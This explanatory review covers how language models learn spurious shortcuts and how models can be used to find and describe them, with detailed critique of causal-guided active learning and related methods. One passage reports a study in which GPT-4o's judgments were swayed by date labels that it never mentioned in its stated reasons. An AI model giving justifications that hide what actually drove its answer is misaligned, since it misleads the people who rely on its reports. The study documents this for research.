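# Using language models to discover and describe their own spurious shortcuts

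## What a spurious shortcut is, and why put it into words

A language model learns from its training text which answers tend to go with which inputs, and some of these patterns have little to do with why an answer is right. A well-studied case is in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". In both pairs the second sentence reuses the words of the first, and typical models of the late 2010s answered yes to both.

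*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) looked for the source of this error in MNLI, the dataset on which those models had trained. It found 2,158 training pairs that support the rule "if the words overlap, answer yes" and only 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 may teach a model little. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not, so a model can keep the overlap rule and add a crude rule about negation. The paper also introduced HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The overlap rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the wrong answer on half of them. Four models with high MNLI scores mostly got fewer than 10% of that half right, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and object.

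### A fact about the data and a fact about the model

The count of 2,158 against 261 describes a dataset, and anyone can check it without running a model, while the HANS scores describe four models. A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that correlates with a label in the data but does not determine it. A *shortcut* is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on, and *reliance* means that the model's answers change because of the feature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction formally. A task has a set of relevant input features, and any correlation between another input feature and the target is spurious, however strong it is. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Finding a spurious correlation in training data therefore identifies only a possible shortcut.

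The task determines which features are relevant. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds and relies on the background. The background is spurious if the aim is to recognise the bird, but if the aim is to sort the same photographs by habitat, it is the relevant feature and the plumage is spurious.

To show that a model relies on a feature, you have to change the feature and see whether the model's answers change. One way is a *counterfactual edit*, a small change to an input that removes or adds one feature and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Another is to reverse the correlation in the test data. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, inserted the word "honestly" into a set of comments labelled by emotion, never for neutral comments and always for excited ones. BERT reached 91.4% accuracy on test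 comments with the same pattern and 20.3% when they reversed the pattern. They repeated the test with less obvious features, including two that no list of suspicious words would have caught: formal versus casual register, and remarks about a beer's aroma in a task about its feel in the mouth. BERT lost accuracy on every kind.

### The causal picture

Du, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models*, put the idea in symbols. Let X be a piece of text and Y the text that follows it, or the answer to it. In a given corpus,

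P(Y|X) = P(f_S(X), g_B(X) | X)

where f_S is the relationship that runs through the meaning of X, and g_B is the biased relationship, whatever else about X happens to predict Y in that corpus. The equation is shorthand. Taken literally its right-hand side is trivial, since X fixes both f_S(X) and g_B(X). The intended claim is that Y depends on X by two routes, and that a model trained to predict Y from X learns both, because both lower its training error.

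The meaning-based route should hold across datasets because meaning is what makes the answer correct. "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", no matter who collects the sentence pairs or how. Whether the biased route works depends on how people produced the data. McCoy and colleagues suspected that any crowdsourced inference dataset would contain few pairs that contradict the overlap rule, and they designed HANS so that overlap would be useless as a predictor. Moving from MNLI to HANS therefore greatly reduces the accuracy of a model that relies on g_B, but not of one that uses only f_S.

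The training objective does not favor f_S, because labels specify the right answer but not why it is right. The 2024 survey lists conditions that make a model more likely to learn the shortcut: it may be easier to learn, or the relevant features may be noisier.

The argument has a weak spot, because the biased route *need not* hold elsewhere but may. Du and colleagues give the opening "The physician hired the secretary because", which is followed by "he" more often than "she" in a corpus with a gender bias. That bias could well appear in every corpus anyone collects. The survey separates such world-induced correlations from sampling-induced ones, which arise when the collection process distorts the data. A feature can therefore be stable across datasets and still be spurious for the task at hand, which someone has to define.

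Two inputs can be evidence of a spurious shortcut if a model represents them almost identically even though their correct answers differ. The representation has probably lost the difference in meaning between them and kept something else they share. Two such inputs form a *counter-example pair*.

### The test sets

Research on this topic often uses the same few test sets. MNLI contains pairs of sentences from ten genres of English, labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. HANS is a companion set in which the overlap rule does not predict the label. BBQ and UnQover are question-answering sets that test for stereotypes, nine types in BBQ and four in UnQover, and a higher score suggests that a model relies less on stereotypes.

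In Chatbot and MT-Bench, the model judges which of two responses is better. It is scored on agreement with the majority of human annotators. Known shortcuts include a response's position and its length. The score will not reveal a shortcut that the annotators share with the model.

CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not. Words for gender or race tend to occur with the toxic label. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) trained BERT in the ordinary way and measured 85.2% accuracy overall but 63.5% on minority examples, where the usual pairing of feature and label does not hold. Because an average can hide such a gap, researchers often report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and feature where the model does worst.

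### Whether current models still take shortcuts

The original overlap error had largely gone from the best models by 2024. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, found that GPT-4 answered correctly on every HANS word-overlap pair where the answer is no. But its accuracy fell from 85.6% on standard pairs to 54.3% when they appended a logically irrelevant clause such as "and green is not red". Llama-2-13B-chat scored 6.0% and 0.8% on two other HANS subsets where the answer is no. These models are old, but the results show that a model can pass a test for a known shortcut while another goes unnoticed.

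The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from asking models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on this question, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The correct answer is always "drive", because the car has to be there, so each change of distance works as a counterfactual edit. For comparison, the paper also varied the distance to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve in both settings. The need for the car only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, and six of the seven models switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

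The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car wash right, but its curve had the same slope as the others, and its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model does not rely on the cue. To separate the two, Li and colleagues used 100 pairs of scenarios in which a tiny edit, such as changing the item to be moved from a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right choice. Their score is S = p_A − p_R, where p_A is the probability that a model picks the demanding option when the requirement holds, and p_R is the same probability after the edit. A model that always picks the demanding option has an S of zero despite its perfect p_A, because its p_R is equally high.

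| Model (July 2026 versions) | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

These models handle most of the scenarios well, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matches the human raters. The models mostly miss requirements in scenarios of the car-wash type, where something has to be physically present. GPT-5.4 picked the demanding option in only 47% of samples in those scenarios. This behavioural evidence shows that answers follow the distance cue, but not how the models compute those answers or what in their training data led them to follow the cue.

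A study from the year before, *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, also controlled the training data. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual pattern and 40% in a pattern from another subject. It also gave the trained answer 93% of the time when antonyms reversed the prompt's meaning. It did so only 13% of the time for nonsense prompts, so the paper's most striking example, a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is less typical. Results for models without this fine-tuning were mixed. When the sentence pattern came from another domain, OLMo-2-7B dropped from 85% to 48% on a sentiment task, while Llama-4-Maverick dropped only from 84% to 81% on an inference task.

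Other recent work uses "shortcut" more loosely. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use it to mean reaching a right answer without the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. They judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the science answers credited to frontier models as correct came from shortcuts. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models often skip the intermediate steps of a multi-step question by associating the question directly with an answer. Both findings are a problem for benchmarks, but these shortcuts need not depend on a particular feature of the input that someone could name and remove.

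### What a description adds

The established remedy for a known or suspected shortcut is *rebalancing*, which means reweighting, resampling or regrouping the training data so that a spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Rebalancing doesn't require anyone to describe the shortcut in words. For example, a training comment with a weight of five counts five times, whether or not anyone knows why it needed the extra weight.

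A *description* is the shortcut stated in a sentence or as a small executable test, so people can read and dispute it. For the judging task, Du and colleagues obtained one description about how long or complex a response is, and another about whether it gives specific details or sounds confident. A confident tone seems a plausible shortcut, but specific details may be what makes one response better than another. A reader who thinks so can remove that half of the description, which they couldn't do with a column of weights. A description also implies a prediction about the model that an experiment can refute.

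A description can also be reused with another model, whereas a weight applies only to one example in one training set. Du and colleagues took descriptions drawn from Llama-2-13B-chat and added them to GPT-4's prompts. GPT-4's scores rose on five of six test sets, including by about one point on the two judging sets and almost ten points on UnQover, but fell on BBQ from 90.7% to 87.0%. These results are encouraging for reuse, though the drop on BBQ suggests that a warning suited to one model can hurt another's performance.

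One risk of describing a shortcut in words is that a fluent description may fit the examples it was based on and still be wrong about the model.

The process therefore has four steps. First, researchers find examples on which the *target model*, the model whose shortcuts they are looking for, seems to follow a spurious feature. They can save effort with *active learning*, which means asking an outside source about only the most informative examples. Second, a *describing model*, which may be the target model itself, turns the examples into a description. Third, the researchers test whether the description is true of the target model. Fourth, they use the description to change the training data or for *in-context learning*, which steers a model with instructions or examples in its prompt and leaves its weights unchanged.

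The claim that a model discovers its "own" shortcuts can have three meanings. In the weakest, the shortcut is the target model's, but everything else may come from outside. In the second, the target model's internal states are used to find examples that reveal the shortcut. In the strongest, the target model itself describes the shortcut in words. Causal-guided active learning, the method of Du and colleagues, fits the second meaning because it used Llama-2's internal states to select the examples and GPT-4 to write the descriptions.

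Some evidence counts against the strongest reading. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six somewhat older models choose between two answers to a factual question, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. The swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its reasons on factual questions and in 5% on creative writing, although the labels swayed its choices about equally in both. However, the instructions asked only for a concise justification, and nobody asked these models directly about the dates.

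## Finding the examples that expose a shortcut

A model's errors are an obvious place to look for shortcuts, but an error can also occur because the text is ambiguous, the model lacks a fact, or an annotator picked the wrong label. Some methods, such as the rebalancing method Just Train Twice, use every training error anyway. Causal-guided active learning instead matches each error with examples that the model gets right, and keeps only counter-example pairs, in which the model represents the two inputs almost identically although their correct answers differ. Du and colleagues treat what the two inputs share as a spurious feature.

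### The four conditions

Let i be the example the model answers correctly and j the one it misses (the paper swaps these letters in places). Y is the correct answer to an example and Ŷ is the model's answer. H is a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers the model computes as it processes the input. Du and colleagues take it from the model's top layer at the last token, the final word or word fragment of the input. A pair has to meet four conditions.

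| Condition | In symbols | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-example pair | cos(H_i, H_j) > τ and Y_i ≠ Y_j | Finds examples that the model represents alike although their correct answers differ |
| Predictive criterion | Ŷ_i = Y_i or Ŷ_j = Y_j | Drops pairs where the model may have understood neither text |
| Influential criterion | Ŷ_j ≠ Y_j and p_j(Y_j) < τ_p | Keeps errors where the model gave the correct answer a low probability |
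| Typical criterion | Ŷ_i = Ŷ_j | Keeps pairs where the shortcut seems to push both answers the same way |

Here cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The model gives the correct answer on j probability p_j(Y_j), and the researchers choose the thresholds τ and τ_p. The paper states the conditions more generally, with a graded measure of how similar two answers are, but in the experiments two answers either match exactly or don't.

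With exact matching, the conditions overlap. If the model gives both examples the same answer and the correct answers differ, it can be right about at most one. The predictive criterion then requires it to be right about exactly one, so the influential criterion adds only the low-probability requirement. In a selected pair, therefore, the two examples have similar hidden states, and the model gives both the same answer, which is right for i and wrong for j by a wide margin.

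The predictive criterion is a weak safeguard. A model that answers "entailment" to everything understands nothing, but it would still pass on about two-thirds of the MNLI pairs whose correct answers differ, assuming MNLI's three labels are equally common. On a task with two possible answers, it would pass on every such pair.

### A readable pair and an unreadable one

One pair that Du and colleagues found for Llama-2-13B-chat comes from MNLI. In example i, the first sentence gives a sewing speed of thirteen to sixteen inches a second or more, and the second is "it's possible to seam more than 13 inches a second". The model correctly answered "entailment". In example j, the first sentence is "that was robert frost" and the second is "robert frost was a poet". The model again answered "entailment", but the correct label is "neutral" because the first sentence doesn't mention Frost's occupation.

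Du and colleagues interpret this pair as a case of the overlap rule, since in both examples the second sentence reuses many words from the first. That is plausible, but Frost was a poet, so the model may have said yes because the second sentence is true. One pair isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so Du and colleagues rely on a pattern across many similar pairs.

Other pairs meet all four conditions but suggest no pattern. In one, the model correctly judged that "when the next modernist revolution comes around, he'll be ready" entails "the man will be prepared". It also judged that "today, nothing remains except the foundations" entails "the rest was destroyed centuries ago", where the correct label is "neutral". Du and colleagues call this pair an outlier and found hardly any meaningful bias in it. The error looks like an ordinary mistake, in which the model overlooked that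 the first sentence gives no date for the destruction. The four conditions alone therefore do not separate shortcuts from other errors. Separating them depends on a later step, which groups the pairs into clusters and excludes the outliers.

### Thousands of pairs from a few dozen errors

Du and colleagues set the thresholds to get 10,000 to 30,000 pairs. These contain only 30 to 70 different missed examples, because one missed example can form pairs with many correct answers. On average, each missed example appears in about 140 to 1,000 pairs.

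The number of pairs overstates the amount of evidence. If an annotator mislabelled one of 50 missed examples, that one mistake could appear in hundreds of pairs. The influential criterion may select such mistakes more often, since a model that understood the text correctly would give the wrong label a low probability. Choosing thresholds to reach a target number also means that the similarity required to count as "almost identical" can change from one dataset or model to the next.

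The method seems to need little data, at least on MNLI. Du and colleagues repeated the selection for Llama-2-13B-chat with 20% of the examples, then measured the model's performance with the results in its prompt.

| What the prompt contained | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 65.9 | 52.9 |
| Descriptions from all the data | 67.4 | 55.5 |
| Descriptions from 20% of the data | 67.1 | 55.4 |
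| Missed examples from all the data | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| Missed examples from 20% of the data | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Word overlap is very common in MNLI, so a fifth of the data probably still contains many examples of it. A rarer shortcut could easily be missing from a sample of 30 to 70 errors, and this experiment cannot rule that out.

In another test on MNLI and HANS, Du and colleagues changed the numbers of pairs and missed examples by orders of magnitude, and the scores stayed fairly stable. This suggests that the exact thresholds don't matter much. But getting many more pairs from the same errors means accepting pairs with less similar hidden states. If the scores hardly change when that happens, the similarity of the states may not contribute much either.

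### Whether similar states mean a shared shortcut

There is reason to expect this, but the objection that follows is an inference from how the method works. Du and colleagues do not discuss or test it.

Llama-2 computes its next-token probabilities from the last token's top-layer state, with little more than a matrix multiplication. When the next token is the answer, that state therefore largely encodes the answer. Two inputs for which the model is about to answer "entailment" will tend to have similar states, even if it reached that answer for different reasons. It might have relied on word overlap for the sewing example and on knowledge of American poetry for the Frost example. The similarity of the states would then add little to the typical criterion, and the pair would show only that the model gave the same answer to both examples and was wrong on one of them.

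One detail in the paper fits this worry. Before clustering, Du and colleagues reduce each pair to the parts of its two hidden states that are alike, and two dimensions account for over 96% of the variation in what is left. The datasets they searched for pairs, MNLI, Chatbot and BBQ, each offer three possible answers. Three probabilities that add up to one can vary in only two independent ways, so you would expect about two dimensions if the states mostly encoded the answer. This is only suggestive, because a few unusually large numbers in the hidden states could have the same effect.

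The BBQ pair that Du and colleagues print is more troubling. In both examples, the families of Roberto Mendez and Khalid al-Zoubi are looking for a house. In example i, the Mendez family is using housing vouchers, and the model correctly picks it as the family receiving government benefits. In example j, al-Zoubi is a pharmacist and Mendez is a farm worker, and the question is which family can buy a home without government help. The text doesn't settle this, so the correct answer is "unknown", but the model picks the pharmacist's family.

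The paper describes the shared bias as "occupational status". That could well explain the error in j, but in i both men are farm workers, so the model cannot have used their occupations to choose between the families. Both of the model's answers are also the letter B, which stands for the Mendez family in i and the al-Zoubi family in j. Because the method compares answers as strings, a matching letter seems to be enough to meet the typical criterion. Likewise, two correct answers may count as different only because the options are in a different order.

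The printed Chatbot pair is ambiguous too. The model prefers response B both times, and B is longer both times. Du and colleagues describe the bias as length or complexity, but a preference for the second response would explain the pair equally well.

Du and colleagues have two reasons to think that the pairs share a bias. The first is an assumption that a large enough dataset will contain, for any given example, another with the same spurious features and a different meaning. If so, such pairs should exist. The second and better reason is the descriptions that the pairs produced. These include position, length and formatting on Chatbot, which other researchers had already identified as shortcuts, and they cover seven of the nine types of stereotype in BBQ.

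This is good evidence that the selected examples contain real shortcuts, but weaker evidence that the hidden states helped to find them. A describing model might have recognised the same patterns in a plain list of errors. That seems especially likely for BBQ, whose questions are designed to test for those nine stereotypes, so almost any set of errors would reveal some of them. A simple control, which the paper doesn't report, would be to give the describing model pairs that match in the model's answer and confidence but not in hidden state. If the descriptions were just as good, the hidden states would be unnecessary. Researchers could also take the states from an earlier layer, where they may contain more about the input and less about the coming answer.

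### How far this is active learning

The usual purpose of active learning is to train a model with fewer labels. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The model starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples. In each round, a scoring rule picks a batch from the pool, an outside source labels it, and the model trains on all the labelled examples. According to the survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025), the rounds end when the labelling budget runs out or the model meets some condition, such as no longer improving.

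Causal-guided active learning keeps only the idea of asking about the most informative examples. There are tens of thousands of pairs, but GPT-4 receives at most 500 from each cluster. The dataset is fully labeled from the start, because without labels the method cannot detect that two correct answers differ. The outside source is another model, GPT-4, which supplies descriptions instead of labels. Selection runs once, and the target model learns nothing that could inform a second round.

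*Active Learning by Acquiring Contrastive Examples* (Margatina, Vernikos and colleagues, 2021) describes an older method, also abbreviated CAL. This method also looks for examples that a model represents alike, but it chooses those for which the model's predictions differ most, and it needs no labels in advance. It finds places where a small difference in the input changes the prediction, whereas Du and colleagues look for places where the prediction stays the same but should have changed.

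Needing labels in advance is a drawback, but the labels let the method find confident errors, which ordinary active learning can miss. A common scoring rule picks the examples the model is least certain about. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues simulated data with one feature that determines the label and another that usually agrees with it. The classifier learned to use both, so it confidently misclassified a large region of examples. The scoring rule picked uncertain examples that the classifier already got right, which did little to improve it, and never picked any from the misclassified region.

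There is also evidence for selecting examples by uncertainty. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Chew and Wang, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Tamkin and colleagues that uncertainty-based rules do pick examples on which the relevant and spurious features disagree. The two results are compatible if the model is more uncertain about such examples on average but still confidently wrong about some of them. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues argue that this is the case, so their method averages the model's uncertainty over all the images from each source, such as a hospital or a region, and requests labels from the sources with the highest averages.

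They tested this on images of handwritten digits whose colour is a spurious feature. Always picking the most uncertain source took about 67 labelled images to reach 60% worst-group accuracy. Picking the most uncertain individual images took about 350, and picking at random never reached that accuracy. Uncertainty is therefore useful for choosing a source, but less reliable for choosing individual images. All of these experiments used images, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on text.

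Even well-chosen examples may have little effect on training. Chew and Wang point out that a new batch usually affects training only in proportion to its size. Fifty examples added to a training set of 20,000 would make up about 0.25% of the total, and a large network could memorise them. Their method keeps each new batch separate. It trains the model so that a training step on the older data also lowers its error on the new batch, and it carries what it learns from one round to the next. They report gains in minority-group accuracy of up to 24.0% on CivilComments. Descriptions can address the problem differently, by turning a few dozen examples into a statement that can apply to every input.

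A description could also help researchers choose which examples to label next. If it links the answer "entailment" to word overlap, they could search unlabelled text for sentence pairs with high overlap, have annotators label some of them, check how often the model is wrong, and revise the description. This would test the description on examples that weren't used to produce it, and would add to the 30 to 70 errors it was based on. A small search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no method that does this, though one may well exist.

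The nearest match is *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches for a model's failures by generating new test questions from earlier ones. It describes the failures only after the search ends, so the descriptions don't affect which questions it tries. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the 2024 paper by much of the same team, applies the earlier method to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. It uses the descriptions to rewrite training data, not to request new labels.

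### What the method needs access to

Selecting pairs requires the target model's hidden states and the probability it gives to the correct answer, so the method can't be used on closed models such as GPT-4, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Someone working with a closed model can use descriptions from an open one, but will miss any shortcut that only the closed model takes.

The task also needs a fixed correct answer, so Sun and colleagues could not apply the method to Lima, a dataset of open-ended dialogues. They note that it cannot handle tasks such as writing essays. Even if a graded measure of similarity replaced exact matching, a difference between two reference answers would not show that the model had missed something, because two very different essays can both be good responses to the same request.

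The method is also harder to apply to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At the end of the input, such a model is about to start its reasoning, so the last token's state may contain little about the final answer. The probability of the correct answer will also depend on the reasoning that comes before it. Researchers would first have to decide at which point in the reasoning to take their measurements.

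## Turning examples into a description

The selection step leaves 10,000 to 30,000 counter-example pairs, too many to read and in no useful order. Du and colleagues cluster the pairs by the target model's hidden states, then ask GPT-4 what the pairs in each cluster have in common.

### Sorting the pairs

To sort the pairs, Du and colleagues first reduce each one to a single list of numbers. They compare the two hidden states position by position and measure how far apart the two numbers at position k are, relative to their size:

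r_k = |H_ik − H_jk| / |H_ik + H_jk|

If the ratio r_k is below a cut-off μ, the method keeps the average of the two numbers. Otherwise it writes a zero. For example, with a cut-off of 0.1, 2.0 and 2.2 would be kept as 2.1 because their ratio is about 0.05, while 2.0 and 0.5 would become a zero because their ratio is 0.6. The actual cut-off was apparently set so that only about 15% of positions count as similar on MNLI. The paper's formula omits the absolute value in the denominator, although its text includes it. Code that follows the printed formula would keep every position where the two numbers have a negative sum, however different they are.

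This step is based on the idea that the similar parts of the two states carry the shared bias. But the two inputs also share the task instructions and the model's answer. Of these, only the answer can separate one cluster from another, because the instructions are the same for every pair in a dataset.

Du and colleagues then reduce each list to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They do this because distances between points become nearly equal when there are many dimensions, and clustering then works badly. Next they run DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in the same crowded region and leaves out isolated points, or outliers. Nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance, which suits a search for unknown shortcuts. The researchers found hardly any meaningful bias in the outliers.

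For Llama-2-13B-chat, the pairs formed several distinct groups, and GPT-4 described each group differently, which is some evidence that the clustering is useful. However, the groups might just correspond to the model's answers (A, B, and so on), and the paper doesn't report how answers are distributed across clusters. Even sorting by answer would help a little, since a shortcut often pushes a model towards one answer, as word overlap does towards "entailment".

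### The two prompts

GPT-4 receives up to 500 pairs from each cluster in groups of five, which keeps each prompt short. Every pair comes with the correct answers and the target model's answers. In the prompt for the judging task, Du and colleagues tell GPT-4 that the target model relies on the same type of bias in all of these pairs. They ask GPT-4 to list every feature the model could have used, other than how well each response answers the question, and to pick the one the pairs share. GPT-4 then writes an instruction of the form "X is not related to Y". The example in the prompt is "Race is not related to whether a crime is committed".

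A cluster can therefore produce up to 100 such sentences. In the second prompt, GPT-4 condenses them into at most three, covering the features that appear most often. It may answer "no" if every feature appears only once.

The second prompt works like a vote, so it should remove explanations that fit only one group of five, but the votes are not independent. A dataset yields only 30 to 70 different missed examples, so if a cluster supplies 500 pairs, each missed example appears at least seven times on average. One odd example can then produce the same explanation in several groups. GPT-4's prior expectations can have the same effect. If it has learned from its training data that language models favour long responses, it may suggest length whenever length is a possible explanation.

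The first prompt doesn't allow GPT-4 to answer that five pairs have nothing in common. GPT-4 will therefore describe a bias even when the five mistakes are unrelated, and only the second prompt can filter it out.

### The missing comparison

GPT-4 also has no ordinary examples for comparison, so it cannot tell whether a feature is more common in the counter-example pairs than in the rest of the dataset. In MNLI, for example, many pairs have overlapping words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the two sentences share more than two words in 88.5% of entailment pairs, and its other figures imply about 70% for the remaining pairs. Almost any five counter-example pairs from MNLI would therefore contain plenty of overlap, whether or not it caused the errors. Overlap is a real shortcut for many models, but GPT-4 could have named it without any evidence about this particular model.

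An older formulation includes the comparison from the start. Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, start with two sets of texts, D₀ and D₁, and search for a sentence s that is true more often of texts in D₁ than of texts in D₀:

P(s is true of x | x from D₁) > P(s is true of x | x from D₀)

They suggest using this to find how training data differ from test data, or which inputs activate a particular neuron. To look for shortcuts, you could let D₁ be the inputs a model gets wrong and D₀ the inputs it gets right. Even a noticeable feature would not distinguish the two sets if it were equally common in both.

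*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) compares errors with correct answers, but without using a model to describe the difference. Its method searches for combinations of words that distinguish the two. It chooses among them by the principle of minimum description length, which favours the set of patterns that gives the shortest complete account of the data, so redundant patterns are dropped. The resulting descriptions are precise but can mention only words, so the method would not detect a preference for the second of two responses.

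### What GPT-4 found

On the Chatbot data, GPT-4's descriptions included the position, length and format of a response. Du and colleagues credit these three to earlier research and present two others as previously unreported. One concerns the "length or complexity" of a response, and the other whether it gives specific details or has "a confident tone". On MNLI the method found lexical overlap and "speculative language in the hypothesis", meaning words such as "perhaps" and "possibly" in the second sentence. On BBQ it identified seven of the nine known types of stereotype.

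The claim that "length or complexity" is a new shortcut is weak. The paper's appendix explains this description as a tendency to rate longer responses higher, which is verbosity bias, and the paper lists that among the known shortcuts. Complexity might be a separate feature, but nothing in the paper distinguishes it from length.

Speculative language is more likely to be a new finding, but it isn't clearly spurious. "The man is asleep" entails "The man is possibly asleep", but the reverse isn't true. Words like "possibly" therefore help to determine the correct label, and an instruction that they are unrelated to it is sometimes false. A model may well rely on them too much, for instance by answering "neutral" whenever one appears, but the description isn't that specific.

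The count of seven stereotypes is generous because GPT-4 merged three of them, gender, sexual orientation and religion, into "cultural association of a name". Names often indicate gender and sometimes religion, but they rarely indicate sexual orientation, so someone who read only this description would be unlikely to check for stereotypes about gay people. A stricter count would be four types, plus one vague description that partly covers the other three. GPT-4 may have found a feature that the examples share and still left out information that a user needed.

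### The model that writes the descriptions

According to the abstract, language models themselves find the biased examples and describe the bias. But in the main experiments GPT-4, a much stronger model than the target, wrote every description. To see whether the method depends on GPT-4, Du and colleagues repeated the description step with Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, an open model, and put the resulting descriptions into Llama-2-13B-chat's prompts.

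| Test set | No description | Descriptions by GPT-4 | Descriptions by Qwen1.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 38.9 | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| MT-Bench | 34.5 | 43.3 | 42.8 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| HANS | 52.9 | 55.5 | 55.3 |
| BBQ | 47.6 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| UnQover | 23.4 | 60.3 | 51.0 |

The two describing models did about equally well on five of the six test sets. On UnQover, Qwen's descriptions helped a great deal, but much less than GPT-4's. The method therefore doesn't require GPT-4. But Qwen1.5-72B is more than five times the size of the target model, Llama-2, and the paper includes no run in which Llama-2 described its own shortcuts. The experiment can't show whether either describing model inferred the shortcuts from the pairs or recalled them from training. A useful control would be to ask each model to list likely biases in judging or inference without showing it any pairs.

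### Starting from less information

Other methods give the describing model different material, and this affects which shortcuts it can find.

According to Ravuru and Srivastava, *Discern* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) describes a text classifier's systematic errors in ordinary language. A method that starts from errors can find only shortcuts that have already caused errors, so, like causal-guided active learning, it has trouble with a shortcut that almost always gives the right answer in the available data. For example, few MNLI training pairs contradict the overlap rule, so the rule would cause few errors there even in a model that always followed it.

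*UNMASK* avoids this problem by ignoring errors when it looks for candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o 5,000 MNLI pairs, with the labels removed, in batches of 40. For each batch, they asked for up to five surface patterns that recur across examples but are not needed for the task. For each pattern, GPT-4o wrote a short description, a category, a justification and a line of Python code that returns true or false for any input. The later steps don't use the category, but the researchers kept it in the prompt because it made the proposed patterns more varied.

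GPT-4o is given neither the correct labels nor the target model's answers, so it cannot determine whether a pattern predicts anything or whether a model relies on it. Later stages check both against data, first with statistics and then by editing the pattern out of examples. GPT-4o can also miss shortcuts that are rare or hard to notice. A pattern has to recur within a batch of 40 examples, so GPT-4o will usually not mention a feature found in one example in 500. The pattern also has to be expressible in a line of code, which rules out most features that depend on meaning. Zhou, Tang and colleagues planted two such shortcuts in their experiments, casual register and remarks about a beer's aroma, and BERT relied on both. Contractions or slang might partly identify casual register, but no short list of words defines it.

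*UNMASK* also found features that word counts missed. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared the ten features *UNMASK* selected with the ten single words most strongly associated with a label. Those ten words were all insults, while *UNMASK*'s features included words for religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations. Together, the features covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked in the dataset, all except "male" and "female".

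One of the ten features was derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid". These are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so the feature may not be spurious. For film reviews, where the task is to judge whether the review is positive, GPT-4o likewise proposed words such as "superb" and "terrible", even though the prompt told it to leave out anything essential to the task. A describing model evidently needs more than that instruction to separate spurious features from relevant ones, and "speculative language" suggests that GPT-4 had the same difficulty.

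A third approach gives the describing model no examples. *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) starts with an image classifier and a written description of its task. Llama 3.1 8B receives this description and a class name, such as "birdhouse", and lists attributes that might affect accuracy, such as shape or location. It then writes captions like "A photo of a spherical birdhouse". The system retrieves 20 images for each caption and compares the classifier's accuracy across the attribute's values. One classifier did better on rectangular birdhouses than on spherical ones.

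Guimard and colleagues evaluated the method on the biases they could measure with existing human annotations. For each bias, they recorded whether the method detected it and whether it got the direction right.

| Data and method | Found, right direction | Found, wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, task description only | 10.8–12.3% | 6.9–7.8% | 80.8–81.5% |
| Faces, captions of errors | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
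| Objects, task description only | 7.5–11.2% | 7.2–12.0% | 76.9–85.1% |
| Objects, captions of errors | 2.1–2.6% | 1.7–2.2% | 95.3–95.9% |

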